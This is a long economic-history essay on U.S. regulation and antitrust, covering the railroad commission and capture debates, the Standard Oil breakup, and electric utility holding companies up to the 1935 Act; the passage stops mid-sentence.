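Suppose the precaution costs 1 per unit, the probability of an accident is 0.10 without it and 0.05 with it, and an inspector has a 0.5 chance of noticing that it is missing. To make the precaution worthwhile for the firm, the fine per unit must be at least 20 under strict liability, 10 under negligence and 2 under regulation. The fine can be smallest under regulation because a firm that skips the precaution is much more likely to pay it.

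Now suppose that a firm can escape any fine by spending a fixed sum X on lawyers, delay or political pressure. It will do so whenever the fine is larger than X. The necessary fines grow in proportion to the firm, but X does not, so the cost of escape per unit of size, X/S, falls as the firm grows. If X is 1,000, firms of different sizes compare as follows:

| Firm size S | X/S | Fine needed under strict liability | Fine needed under negligence | Fine needed under regulation | What still works |
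|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 800 | 400 | 80 | All three |
| 80 | 12.5 | 1,600 | 800 | 160 | Negligence and regulation |
| 200 | 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 | Regulation only |
| 600 | 1.7 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 | None |

Glaeser and Shleifer see roughly this history in the United States. In 1830 firms were small, and lawsuits were enough to restrain them. By 1888 a modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Raising the fines would not have helped, because a larger fine only gives the firm more reason to fight it.

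No fine can deter the firm of size 600 in the example, but the state has other options. If inspectors caught the missing precaution 80% of the time, the necessary fine would fall to 750, which is less than the cost of escaping it. The state could also raise X by making officials harder to corrupt, which is how Glaeser and Shleifer interpret the period's civil service reforms. Finally, the state could break the firm into three firms of size 200, each small enough to regulate. Glaeser and Shleifer think that campaigns to break up the largest companies were partly an attempt to protect the courts and legislatures from them.

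The model depends on several assumptions:

- The precaution has to be worth taking. In the example, an accident must do more than 20 of harm per unit of size.
- Regulation is crude, because the inspector cannot tell which firms benefit from the precaution. If it is useless for half of them, the harm has to exceed 40 per unit before regulation is better than doing nothing.
- The inspector must be more likely to notice a missing precaution than an accident is to happen. This is plausible for brakes or warning labels, but much less so for anything that is hard to see or measure.
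- The cost of escape must not grow with the firm. It does grow when two rich opponents bid for the same judge, as Vanderbilt and Gould did.

The thresholds in the table also have a timing problem. They hold only if the firm pays X once it faces a fine, but Glaeser and Shleifer write that the firm buys its influence before any accident. If the firm of size 600 had to spend 1,000 in advance, it would compare that with the full cost of the precaution, which is only 600. It would then take the precaution under either negligence or regulation, so regulation would have no advantage over negligence.

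The railroad commission fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model awkwardly. The commission of 1887 dealt mainly with prices rather than safety, and it is hard to check by inspection whether a price is "reasonable". The commission also still needed the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that a court is harder to subvert when a powerful regulator brings the case than when an injured individual does. The commission won only 3 of 35 cases, which is not encouraging, but this does not show that anyone corrupted the judges, who may simply have read a weak statute correctly.

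### Whether the railroads captured the commission

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroads wanted federal regulation because their own cartels kept failing. Several railroads between Chicago and the East Coast repeatedly agreed to keep rates up, but the agreements broke down when a member cut its price, often secretly, to win traffic. The 1887 Act banned pools, but it also banned rebates and required published rates, which made cheating easier to detect. If Kolko was right, the commission was useful to the industry from the beginning.

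Share prices provide one test, because investors who expect a new law to increase railroad profits should bid up railroad shares when they hear about it. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that railroad shares rose significantly in response to the Act and fell when the courts restricted the commission in the 1890s. If the commission had been hurting the railroads, its defeats in court should have raised their share prices.

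Evidence from share prices needs some care, because investors usually learn about a law gradually. Binder (1985) examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that share prices had surprisingly little power to detect their effects. But wheat prices also support Kolko's view. Blonigen and Cristea (2013), in *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs*, compared wheat prices in different American cities, using European cities as a control group. They found that the Act did not change the average cost of transport but made it much less volatile, as one would expect if price wars had become rarer.

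Small shippers seem to have gained as well. Even historians who share Kolko's view generally accept that rates for short trips fell after 1887. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) explains how the rule on short trips could have helped both railroads and small shippers. The Wabash company could have complied by charging 20 cents from both Gilman and Peoria. The shippers at Gilman would have saved $13 on their carload, and those at Peoria would have paid $13 more. The railroad would also have had a new reason to avoid price wars, since cutting the Peoria rate below 20 cents would have forced it to cut the Gilman rate too. Shippers who had benefited from competition, including many manufacturers, would have lost.

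To test this, Gilligan and colleagues looked at share prices around the Wabash decision and the commission's first interpretations of the rule. They used coal mining companies to represent customers who depended on short trips, because farms had no shares to track. After allowing for general market movements, coal shares rose by 15.8% over the two events. Five groups of railroads rose by between 2.3% and 13.1%, though only two of these gains were clearly distinguishable from zero. Railroads in areas with less competition gained more, but those whose cartels had kept breaking down did not gain more, although Kolko's theory implies that they had the most to gain.

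The Wabash decision is hard to interpret because it both took power away from the states and made a federal law more likely. Railroad investors might have welcomed it just because the states lost power, but that would not explain why coal shares rose. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) found in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* that the railroads still gained from the approach of the Act. The commission's early interpretations of the rule then took back some of those gains, which suggests that the railroads did not already control the commission.

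Glaeser and Shleifer say that industry vehemently opposed the new regulations of the period, but the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* lists some railroad managers, farm groups and merchants among the supporters of the 1887 law. The Act seems most likely to have been a bargain that gave something to both small shippers and the larger railroads.

The case for capture is stronger from 1920 on. That year Congress told the commission to aim for a fair return for the railroads and allowed it to set minimum rates, which protect companies from competition rather than protect their customers. By the 1930s unregulated trucks were undercutting the railroads. *Sunsetting the ICC* describes how Congress responded in 1935 by putting trucks under the commission too, instead of relaxing regulation of the railroads.

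Even then, protection did not make the railroads prosper. In *Slow Train Coming?*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, Scribner (2013) blames a century of severe regulation for nearly ruining the industry. Congress removed most of the controls in 1980.

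## Standard Oil and the first antitrust breakups, 1890 to 1920

Standard Oil, the most notorious recipient of railroad rebates, controlled about 90% of American oil refining by 1879. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890, but no president used it against Standard Oil until 1906, and the company was not broken up until 1911. By then rivals in new oilfields had taken a good part of its business, so it is hard to tell how much the breakup achieved.

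### How Standard Oil took over refining

When John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, they had about 10% of the refining business. Refineries were cheap to build, and a hundred or more small companies turned crude oil into kerosene for lamps. Standard bought most of them. *Predatory Price Cutting*, a 1958 paper by the economist John McGee, examined the record of the federal trial and found that the company had acquired 123 refineries and dismantled at least 75 of them. It often paid in its own shares and kept the former owners on as managers.

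Railroad rebates helped Standard Oil grow. In late 1871 the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad proposed the South Improvement Company, through which the railroads would give Standard secret discounts and divide the oil traffic among themselves. The plan collapsed before it took effect, but in 1871 and 1872 Rockefeller bought at least 17 refineries in Cleveland. Lewis Emery, an independent refiner, testified that the sellers had thought their situation was hopeless, but he was recalling conversations from decades earlier and had not been in Cleveland at the time.

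An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the rebates, noting that other refiners got them too. Standard could fill whole trains, which saved the railroads money, and it built its own tank cars when the railroads would not. This may explain why Standard paid less, but the smaller refiners still had to compete with a company that shipped its oil for less.

Standard also built and bought pipelines. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, notes that it used them to control output in the industry's early years. Several refinery owners told the court they had sold because they could not get enough crude oil or could not ship what they made. C. J. Castle, who had a small refinery in Cleveland, complained that he could not get crude from Standard's pipeline. Emery's new refinery in Philadelphia had trouble getting empty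 railroad cars and later ran short of crude. He asked $750,000 for it and accepted $275,000. Another refinery earned half its net profit from railroad business. The railroad officials who owned shares in it feared losing that business, and the owners leased the refinery to Standard.

### Whether it ruined rivals by selling below cost

The journalist Ida Tarbell described a harsher method in her 1904 history of the company. She wrote that Standard cut its price below cost wherever it had a competitor, covered the losses with high prices elsewhere, and raised the price again once the competitor had gone. In one case its agents told dealers in South Bend, Washington, that they would not let in another carload of a rival's oil unless it sold at half its cost. Tarbell was not neutral, since her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's main competitors. But the government also accused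 Standard in court of doing this in over a hundred local markets.

McGee thought the story made no economic sense. Suppose Standard sells 750 of every 1,000 barrels in some market and its rivals sell the other 250. If Standard cuts the price to a dollar below everyone's cost, it loses $750 and the rivals together lose $250. The rivals can also close for a while, leave Standard to supply all 1,000 barrels at a loss, and reopen when the price recovers. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody else can buy their refineries. Standard would do better to spend the money on buying its rivals, because it could then charge monopoly prices at once.

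McGee searched the trial record for refiners whom Standard had driven out by cutting prices, and found almost none. Some refiners who sold to Standard had done very well. David Reighard built three refineries and sold all of them to Standard. The last two together had cost him at most $500,000, and he received more than $1.2 million for them, nearly all in certificates of the Standard Oil trust. McGee concluded that Standard had not systematically used price cuts to reduce competition, if it had used them at all.

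Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, the only way to show that it did not sell below cost. When a former employee testified to a price war and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the accusation as answered. A witness from Augusta, Georgia, said that Standard cut prices to drive out competitors, but only as a last resort. McGee counted that qualification in Standard's favour, although it does not rule out selling below cost. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, reviewed the same record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing.

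McGee also leaves out what other refiners learn from a price war. Reighard's success shows that when a company pays generously for refineries, people build them in order to sell them. A company known for ruinous price wars can buy refineries for less, and fewer people will build them. McGee still seems mostly right about refining, because purchases and control of transport explain Standard's rise well enough. He is less convincing about local kerosene dealers, where the testimony is contradictory and Standard could have punished a few to deter the rest.

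In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court cited his article to support the view that companies rarely attempt predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed. According to Leslie, plaintiffs have generally lost such cases before trial since then. Wright (2013), in *What Would Predatory Pricing Law be without John McGee*, disputes that McGee distorted the law.

How much all this cost consumers is uncertain. Bittlingmayer (1993), in *The Stock Market and Early Antitrust Enforcement*, cites a finding that the gap between crude and refined prices narrowed after the companies formed a trust in 1882. The gap widened after 1900, as crude became much cheaper and refined products did not. But Crandall attributes part of this to growing demand for gasoline, which refiners could not yet make in large quantities.

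### Ohio's ruling and New Jersey's charter

The trust was a way of running companies in several states as one business. Stockholders gave their shares to a group of trustees and received certificates that paid them part of the combined profits. The agreement was secret until New York's senate and Congress investigated in 1888. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, then sued. The Ohio businessman Marcus Hanna was among those who tried to talk him out of it, according to Tarbell's account, republished as The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*.

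In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court considered whether the company itself had joined the trust, whether it had the power to do so, and whether the state had waited too long to object. The court ruled that the company's charter did not allow it to operate under the trust agreement. The owners gave up the trust but kept working together in what *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) calls a less formal "community of interest".

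In 1889 New Jersey legalized holding companies, which exist mainly to own controlling shares in other companies. In 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey acquired the shares of the other Standard Oil companies, and the owners were again running a single business, this time with a state's express permission and under a charter that Ohio could not revoke.

### A law that the government barely used

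Standard was organized nationally, and in 1890 Congress passed a national law that seemed to apply to it, the Sherman Act. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade between states, and section 2 bans monopolizing that trade. But in 1895 the Supreme Court ruled in the Knight case, about a combination of sugar refiners, that manufacturing was not commerce, so Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover a merger of manufacturers. Two years later the Court began to strike down price-fixing agreements between railroads, and it later struck down one between makers of iron pipe.

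Companies could therefore no longer avoid competition by agreeing on prices, but they could apparently merge. The pipe makers merged in 1898, before they had lost their final appeal. Between 1895 and 1904 the United States had the largest wave of mergers in its history, and many of the new companies controlled more than 70% of the national market for their product.

President William McKinley's administration brought three antitrust cases, against targets such as coal dealers in California and livestock dealers in Kansas City. His attorneys general said the Knight decision left them helpless. Baker, Frydman and Hilt think this was an excuse (*Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, 2018). The government had argued the Knight case badly, and later decisions gave it other approaches to try. George Edmunds, one of the Sherman Act's drafters, said the country needed "competent and earnest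 administration of the laws that exist" more than it needed new ones.

McKinley also owed a good deal to big business. Hanna, who had tried to save Standard from Watson, ran his 1896 campaign and raised at least $3.5 million for it, while the Democrats raised just over $400,000. The two largest donors were Standard Oil and J. P. Morgan's bank.

### What investors thought of Theodore Roosevelt

Theodore Roosevelt became vice president partly because New York's insurance companies wanted him out of the governor's office, where he had blocked the reappointment of a corrupt insurance regulator. The state's Republican boss got rid of him by putting him on the national ticket, which appalled Hanna. On 6 September 1901 an anarchist shot McKinley, who seemed to be recovering but died eight days after the shooting.

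Baker and colleagues used the shooting to measure how much the choice of president mattered to antitrust enforcement. It was a better test than an election, because investors usually have a good idea who will win an election. In September 1901, the news about the president reversed three times in ten days, while the laws, the courts, Congress and even the attorney general stayed the same. The researchers collected the share prices of 48 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, 28 of them railroads. Half of the companies had recently taken part in a merger, which made them likely targets if the government began to enforce the Sherman Act. For each company, the researchers calculated how far its share price moved beyond what the overall market's movement would predict.

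| Trading day, September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices | Further change for recently merged companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | McKinley shot | −6.2% | −1.8 |
| 9 | Doctors expect him to live | +3.3% | +2.0 |
| 13 | He is close to death | −5.1% | −1.4 |
| 16 | Roosevelt promises to keep McKinley's policies | +4.9% | +2.0 |

Merged companies lost about 1.5 to 2 points more than the others on bad days and gained more by about the same margin on good days. Companies that had tried to merge and failed, and so might have welcomed action against larger rivals, did better than average on the bad days. The second fall, on 13 September, is the most informative because the only thing that had changed was that Roosevelt was now almost certain to become president. Investors who feared only anarchists had already had a week to sell.

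Roosevelt and McKinley also disagreed about tariffs, but controlling for exports made little difference to the results. A similar check on labour policy was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The study leaves out Standard Oil because Rockefeller had refused to list it on the exchange.

### Northern Securities

Roosevelt soon broke his promise. In November 1901 Morgan set up the Northern Securities Company, a holding company with $300 million in capital, to own two competing railroads in the northwest and a third that linked them to Chicago. Roosevelt had his attorney general study the merger in secret and announced a lawsuit on 19 February 1902. Morgan went to Washington and suggested that the president "send your man to my man" to fix whatever was wrong, but the case went ahead. When the lawsuit was announced, shares in recently merged companies fell about 1.3% relative to those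 of other companies, although nobody could yet know whether the government would win.

The government won the Northern Securities case in March 1904 by five votes to four. Only four of the five justices in the majority were prepared to ban every merger between competitors, but the ruling meant that a holding company no longer offered protection from the Sherman Act. Roosevelt used the victory cautiously. Bittlingmayer points out that the government filed no new antitrust cases from September 1903 until after the 1904 election, and that the attorney general assured business there would be no "running amuck". Roosevelt's administration still brought 43 cases over his whole presidency.

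The fears of 1901 proved reasonable for the railroads. Baker and colleagues compared railroad accounts from 1895 to 1905 and found that, after Roosevelt took office, annual profits as a share of assets fell by half a percentage point more at recently merged railroads than at others, a difference equal to about a tenth of average profitability in 1901. The accounts cannot show whether shippers benefited through lower rates. This loss and the swings in share prices both occurred without a new antitrust statute from Congress.

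### The suit against Standard Oil

Public anger at Standard had been growing since Tarbell's articles began appearing in 1902. At least fourteen states sued the company in the year and a half before the federal government did. In May 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations reported that Standard had gained an unfair advantage from railroad rebates, and on 15 November the government filed its Sherman Act case. The following August a court fined Standard $29 million in a separate case over rebates, though an appeals court overturned the fine in 1908. Standard offered to settle the antitrust suit, but the attorney general refused.

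A federal court in St. Louis ordered Standard Oil's dissolution in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision on 15 May 1911. The Court's ruling, *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), also changed the meaning of the Sherman Act. The Act bans "every" contract or combination in restraint of trade, but almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a seller who promises goods to one buyer cannot sell them to another. Chief Justice Edward White held that judges should read the Act "in the light of reason" and forbid only unreasonable restraints. Under this "rule of reason", a restraint was unlawful if it led to higher prices, lower output or worse quality, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. Standard lost even under this more lenient test, because the way it had combined so many companies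 led the Court to infer that it meant to exclude others from the trade. Investors in other companies seem to have been relieved, as the Dow Jones industrial average rose 2.3% on the decision.

The Court gave the New Jersey company six months to hand its shares in the subsidiaries to its own stockholders. Someone who owned 1% of the parent received 1% of its holding in each new company. The number of new companies is 34 in most accounts, though Crandall counts 38. The judges left each company with whatever assets it already had. Standard of California and Standard of New Jersey had extensive pipelines and sales networks, while Standard of Kansas had neither. South Penn Oil produced crude but had no pipeline. Ten of the companies were refiners, mostly far apart, with the same owners and few reasons to compete.

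The breakup was quick because the companies were linked by shareholdings, which existed only because courts recognized them. Nobody had to divide a refinery or retrain a worker. Splitting the assets of a single integrated firm would have been much harder.

### Whether the breakup worked

Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million at the time of the ruling to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street must be praying for "another dissolution". *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant effect on Standard's share price at the main stages of the case, and concluded that investors expected the remedy to fail. Crandall similarly found that Standard's shares lost about 11% relative to the market when the government sued, but recovered nearly half of that within five months.

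These tests may start too late. Bittlingmayer notes that Standard's share price had already fallen 22% in the year before the suit, while the market was flat, so investors had probably seen much of the trouble coming. Rockefeller's fortune is also weak evidence about the effects of the remedy. Americans were buying cars in large numbers, gasoline had overtaken kerosene in sales in 1910, and the price of gasoline nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913. Refinery owners might well have grown rich with or without a breakup.

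A better argument against the breakup is that Standard's monopoly was already failing. The fields of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7% of American crude oil in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. These fields were very large, and those on the Gulf coast were close to the sea, so rivals such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build their own pipelines. Standard could not shut them out as it had in Pennsylvania. Its share of refining capacity fell from 82% to 64% in the first twelve years of the century. Standard kept about three-quarters of the kerosene market, but that market was hardly growing, and the company's share of the fuel oil market fell from 85% to 31%.

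Crandall also tested whether the breakup affected crude oil output and prices between 1889 and 1917, allowing for economic growth, cars and the new oil fields. He found no benefit, and possibly a small fall in output. But he had only six years of data after the breakup, three of them during a world war, so his method could easily miss a modest improvement. He also observes that the Standard companies' combined share of refining shrank only a little faster after 1911 than before. However, this figure treats the successors as one bloc, and the breakup was meant to make them compete with one another.

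After the breakup, the Standard Oil companies eventually began to compete with each other. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* describes how they expanded beyond the territories the old trust had assigned them and into each other's markets. This took a long time, and common ownership probably slowed it at first. Fifty years after the breakup, eight of them were among the eighteen largest American oil companies.

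The breakup may have had a faster effect on invention. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, a study mainly about telephones, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) also counted American patents granted from 1895 to 1930. The patent office sorts inventions into classes and narrower subclasses. They marked a subclass as related to oil if at least one of its patents from 1931 to 1940 had "oil" in its title or its owner's name, and compared it with the other subclasses in the same class. The two groups followed similar trends until 1912. From 1913 the oil group pulled ahead, and on average the breakup raised its patenting by an estimated 14.9% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

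One weakness of this method is that a subclass that grew for any reason would contain more patents by the 1930s, and so would be more likely to include one that mentions oil. Some of the measured growth could come from how the groups were chosen, and some from the popularity of the car. Neither explains well why the gap opened in 1913, just when patents filed around the time of the breakup were being granted. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise after the breakup of the Bell telephone company in 1984, and think it unlikely that both were coincidences.

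One invention shows how the breakup could have helped. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, developed a way of heating heavy oil under pressure that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel. Headquarters called his plan to use it on a large scale "foolhardy". Once Standard of Indiana was independent, its managers approved the plan, and other successors copied the process. The Cato Institute's essay, which argues that the Court should never have broken up the company, tells this story as a warning about large organizations. It is also a fairly good argument for splitting them up, because after 1911 one company could adopt a good idea that another had rejected.

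The breakup probably did some good, mostly through new technology and only slowly through competition between the successor companies. The new oilfields had done more than the breakup to weaken the monopoly.

### American Tobacco and U.S. Steel

Two weeks after the Standard Oil decision, the Supreme Court ruled against the American Tobacco Company, which made most of the country's cigarettes. This time the lower court divided up factories and brands. American kept 37% of cigarette production, Liggett and Myers got 28%, and Lorillard got 15%. Critics complained that three dominant companies had replaced one and that the large stockholders still held important positions in all three. The court answered that it was not a commerce commission. The companies competed mainly through advertising, and Crandall finds no general fall in cigarette prices.

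The rule of reason worried some reformers because it let judges decide which monopolies were acceptable. In 1914 Congress passed the Clayton Act, which banned specific practices, including the local price cutting that Standard had been accused of. Congress also created the Federal Trade Commission that year to help enforce antitrust law.

The government had meanwhile sued U.S. Steel, another of Morgan's combinations, in October 1911. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled four to three for the company. The majority held that neither size nor unused power was an offence in itself. U.S. Steel had not tried to ruin its competitors, and many of them testified on its behalf. Rivals may be poor judges of such a company, because they benefit when it keeps prices high. Baker and colleagues cite a study which found that the share prices of companies that bought steel rose substantially when the government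 filed the suit, presumably because investors expected a breakup to make steel cheaper.

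## Electric utilities and their holding companies, 1907 to 2005

While the federal government was breaking up Standard Oil, American states were giving electric companies legal monopolies and setting their prices, an arrangement some of the companies had asked for. But by the late 1920s, most local electric companies belonged to holding companies that no state could control. Dozens of these holding companies failed in the Depression, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to split up the rest. The breakups took about fifteen years.

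### A monopoly in return for price control

Because local electricity distribution is a natural monopoly, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, thought that each territory should have only one supplier and that the public should control that supplier's prices. In an 1898 speech, excerpted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898’s Historic Speech*, he said that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor." Frightened investors demand higher returns. *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald 1958) describes how Insull shocked his contemporaries by campaigning for state regulation.

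His reasons were mostly practical. Investors would lend at lower rates to a company with no competitors and a fairly predictable income. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Insull the Father of Light Pt II*, he wanted commissions to set prices at "cost plus reasonable profit". A state commission also suited owners better than the likely alternatives of bargaining with city councils over franchises or losing the business to a city-owned plant.

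Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most other states followed. The usual terms, which some people now propose for AI companies, gave a company the exclusive right to serve an area in return for supplying anyone there who would pay, at prices the commission set. Customers could no longer threaten to switch companies, so they depended on the commission to bargain for them. Because the utility executive Samuel Insull was enthusiastic about regulation, it is natural to suspect regulatory capture, but regulation could have benefited customers as well as owners by making capital cheaper.

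### How a commission sets the price

The traditional formula for allowed revenue also covers depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year as it wears out:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

The *rate base* is the capital invested in the business, less the depreciation that customers have already paid for. Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on fuel, wages and repairs, and has annual depreciation of $20 million and a rate base of $400 million. If the commission allows a return of 8% on the rate base, or $32 million, the company may collect 60 + 20 + 32, or $112 million. If it sells 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours, it charges 4 cents for each. The $32 million has to cover interest on the company's bonds as well as dividends, so only part of it is profit.

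The formula can reward waste. Suppose investors would be satisfied with 6%, and the company is considering $100 million of new equipment that would last twenty years and save $10 million a year in fuel and wages. The equipment would really cost $11 million a year, made up of $5 million in depreciation and $6 million for investors, so a company trying to keep its costs down would not buy it. A regulated company might:

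| Millions of dollars a year | Without the equipment | With the equipment, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 60 | 50 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 25 |
| Allowed return (8% of rate base) | 32 | 40 |
| Allowed revenue | 112 | 115 |
| Return that investors require (6%) | 24 | 30 |
| Extra profit for stockholders | 8 | 10 |

If customers buy as much electricity as before, they pay $3 million more. Of this, $1 million is wasted on the equipment and the other $2 million goes to stockholders.

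This incentive to overinvest is the Averch-Johnson effect. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, derived it for a monopoly that maximizes its profit under a limit on its rate of return, and applied it to telephone and telegraph companies. If *r* is the true cost of capital and *s* is the higher return that the commission allows, the company chooses its equipment as if capital cost only

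r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the company's profit would rise if the commission let it collect one more dollar. If r is 6%, s is 8% and λ is 0.5, the company behaves as if capital cost 4%. At 4%, the equipment in the example would seem to cost $9 million a year and save $10 million, so the company would buy it.

The incentive disappears if the allowed return exactly equals the cost of capital, but no commission knows the cost of capital that precisely. Cutting the allowed return from 8% to 7% could even make the problem worse, because a company that earns a smaller margin on each dollar has to invest more to make the same profit.

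*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) cites four studies from the 1970s that found overinvestment by electric companies. It contrasts the theory with the view of the economist Paul Joskow, who thought commissions seldom recalculated prices unless a company asked for an increase. If so, a company could keep any savings it made in the meantime, which would give it a reason to avoid waste.

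Commissions can also refuse to add an investment to the rate base. *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent 1993), a history by the head of the federal Energy Information Administration, describes how they did this in the late 1970s, when many companies had built power stations for growth in demand that never came. That overbuilding is weak evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, since the companies may have made bad forecasts. By 1981 most of the companies were earning less than their commissions allowed.

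### Whether commissions lowered prices

Until the 1960s economists generally assumed that commissions kept electricity prices well below what a monopoly would charge. Stigler and Friedland were the first to test this, in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). About a third of the states did not yet regulate electric companies in 1920, so the two economists could compare prices in states with and without regulation in the early 1920s. They allowed for differences in income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Regulation seemed to change prices by less than 5%, and even that result was statistically weak. They suggested that electric companies had little power to overcharge, because customers and capital could go elsewhere.

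In Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman explains that Stigler and Friedland had mistakenly marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1 and used common logarithms instead of natural ones. Together these errors made the estimated effect about 23 times too small, so a price cut of a quarter would look like a cut of little more than 1%. Peltzman reran the main calculations on the original data and found that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

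The corrected estimate is no more statistically significant than the original, so the data are compatible with a large price cut or with none. The comparison may also understate what price control can do. As Kent notes, some states without a commission left electric companies to city governments, so prices in "unregulated" states were sometimes controlled too. Stigler and Friedland's result therefore does not show that the commissions failed. Their lasting contribution was to make economists measure the effects of regulation instead of assuming them.

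### Beyond the reach of the states

A state commission could examine the company that owned the local wires. By the 1920s that company usually belonged to a holding company based in another state, which sold it engineering, construction and management services. The local company could not shop around for a better price, because the seller controlled it. Suppose the holding company charged $15 million for a power station that cost $10 million to build. If the commission did not notice, the whole $15 million would go into the rate base, and customers would pay a return on it for decades.

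The Securities and Exchange Commission staff study *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) reports that some holding companies made profits of 50% to more than 300% of cost on the services they sold to their local companies. Others borrowed from their local companies and might give only an unsecured promise to repay.

States could do little about this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that they could not regulate wholesale electricity sales across state lines, much as it had ruled on railroad rates in the Wabash case. Congress had responded to Wabash within months but took eight years to respond to this ruling. Kent adds that the state commissions were short of money and experienced staff, so holding companies could outspend them in court even where the states had legal authority.

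The owners of a holding company needed surprisingly little capital to control a large business. Local companies raised most of their money from bonds and preferred stock, which carried no votes, and whoever held the common stock was in charge. A holding company could raise the money to buy that common stock in the same way, and a second holding company could then buy control of the first. Kent gives an example with three local companies worth $10 million each. Every company in it gets 25% of its capital from voting stock:

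| Company or companies | Total capital | Cost of all the voting stock |
|---|---|---|
| Three local electric companies | $30,000,000 | $7,500,000 |
| First holding company | $7,500,000 | $1,875,000 |
| Second holding company | $1,875,000 | $468,750 |
| Third holding company | $468,750 | $117,187 |

A fourth holding company could therefore control $30 million of power stations and wires for $117,187, or less than 0.4% of their value. If the local companies rose 5% in value, the fourth company would gain $1.5 million, almost thirteen times what it had paid. But a fall of 0.4% would wipe out its investment.

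Real holding companies were similar. In 1931 five systems were each controlled by owners whose common stock was worth less than 1% of the system's assets, according to the SEC study. Five or six layers of companies were common, and some systems had as many as twelve. By 1932 three groups, including Insull's, controlled nearly half of the country's electricity generation, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

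Holding companies had also done some good. The Federal Trade Commission credited them with bringing electricity to many small towns and making the supply more reliable, and prices had fallen almost every year since the turn of the century. The SEC later argued that these benefits had ended by the 1930s, when holding companies were buying scattered utilities with no reason to run them together.

### Insull's collapse

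Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, once supplied 5,300 communities in 30 states through local companies. It recorded almost no depreciation, which made its profits look larger, and its subsidiaries sold properties to one another at rising prices to increase their value on paper. After the stock market crash of 1929, it still had to pay interest on its bonds and dividends on its preferred stock. It went into receivership in April 1932. Its books had shown a surplus of $2.9 million, but a re-examination showed a deficit of $177.7 million. A jury acquitted Insull of mail fraud in 1934.

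Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt and another 23 defaulted on interest payments. Insull had wanted regulation because electric companies depended on investors, and investors, rather than the state commissions, eventually brought the holding companies down. By then many customers had paid inflated prices and many small investors had lost their savings.

### The "death sentence" and the telegrams

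The Federal Trade Commission spent seven years investigating the industry and filled 101 volumes with its findings. President Franklin Roosevelt, who regarded the holding companies as a kind of "private socialism", wanted to abolish most of them. In February 1935 Senator Burton Wheeler and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced a bill to do so. Its most disputed clause, soon known as the "death sentence", would let the SEC abolish holding companies that could not show they were part of an integrated system. The Senate passed the bill, but the House rejected the clause in early July.

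By then Congress had received more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill, according to *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018). A Pennsylvania congressman noticed that a suspicious number came from the small town of Warren, many from people whose surnames began with B. The manager of the Warren telegraph office told a Senate committee that a utility representative had written the messages himself, signed 1,300 of them with names from the city directory, and paid to send them. The United Press Association reported his testimony that July in *Utility Companies*. The representative worked for Associated Gas & Electric, whose head, Howard Hopson, spent $1 million lobbying against the bill, according to Time. Hopson later went to prison for defrauding the company's investors (Hausman, *Howard Hopson's Billion-Dollar Fraud*).

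Wendell Willkie, a utility executive who later ran for president, said the faked telegrams were a tiny share of the protests from utility stockholders. He was probably right. Investigators found thousands of fakes among hundreds of thousands of messages, and stockholders had good reason to fear that the bill would make their shares worthless. The fakes still damaged the campaign, because members of Congress could no longer tell which messages came from real constituents.

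The committee's methods were also alarming. Its chairman, Senator Hugo Black, asked for the tax returns of two congressmen who had opposed the bill's "death sentence" clause. In October, after the bill became law, his staff began searching private telegrams for anything connected with lobbying. Beito thinks they probably read about five million. Court rulings limited the committee's powers in 1936.

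The two houses reached a compromise in August 1935, and Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on 26 August. It required holding companies that operated in several states to register with the SEC, and set these main rules:
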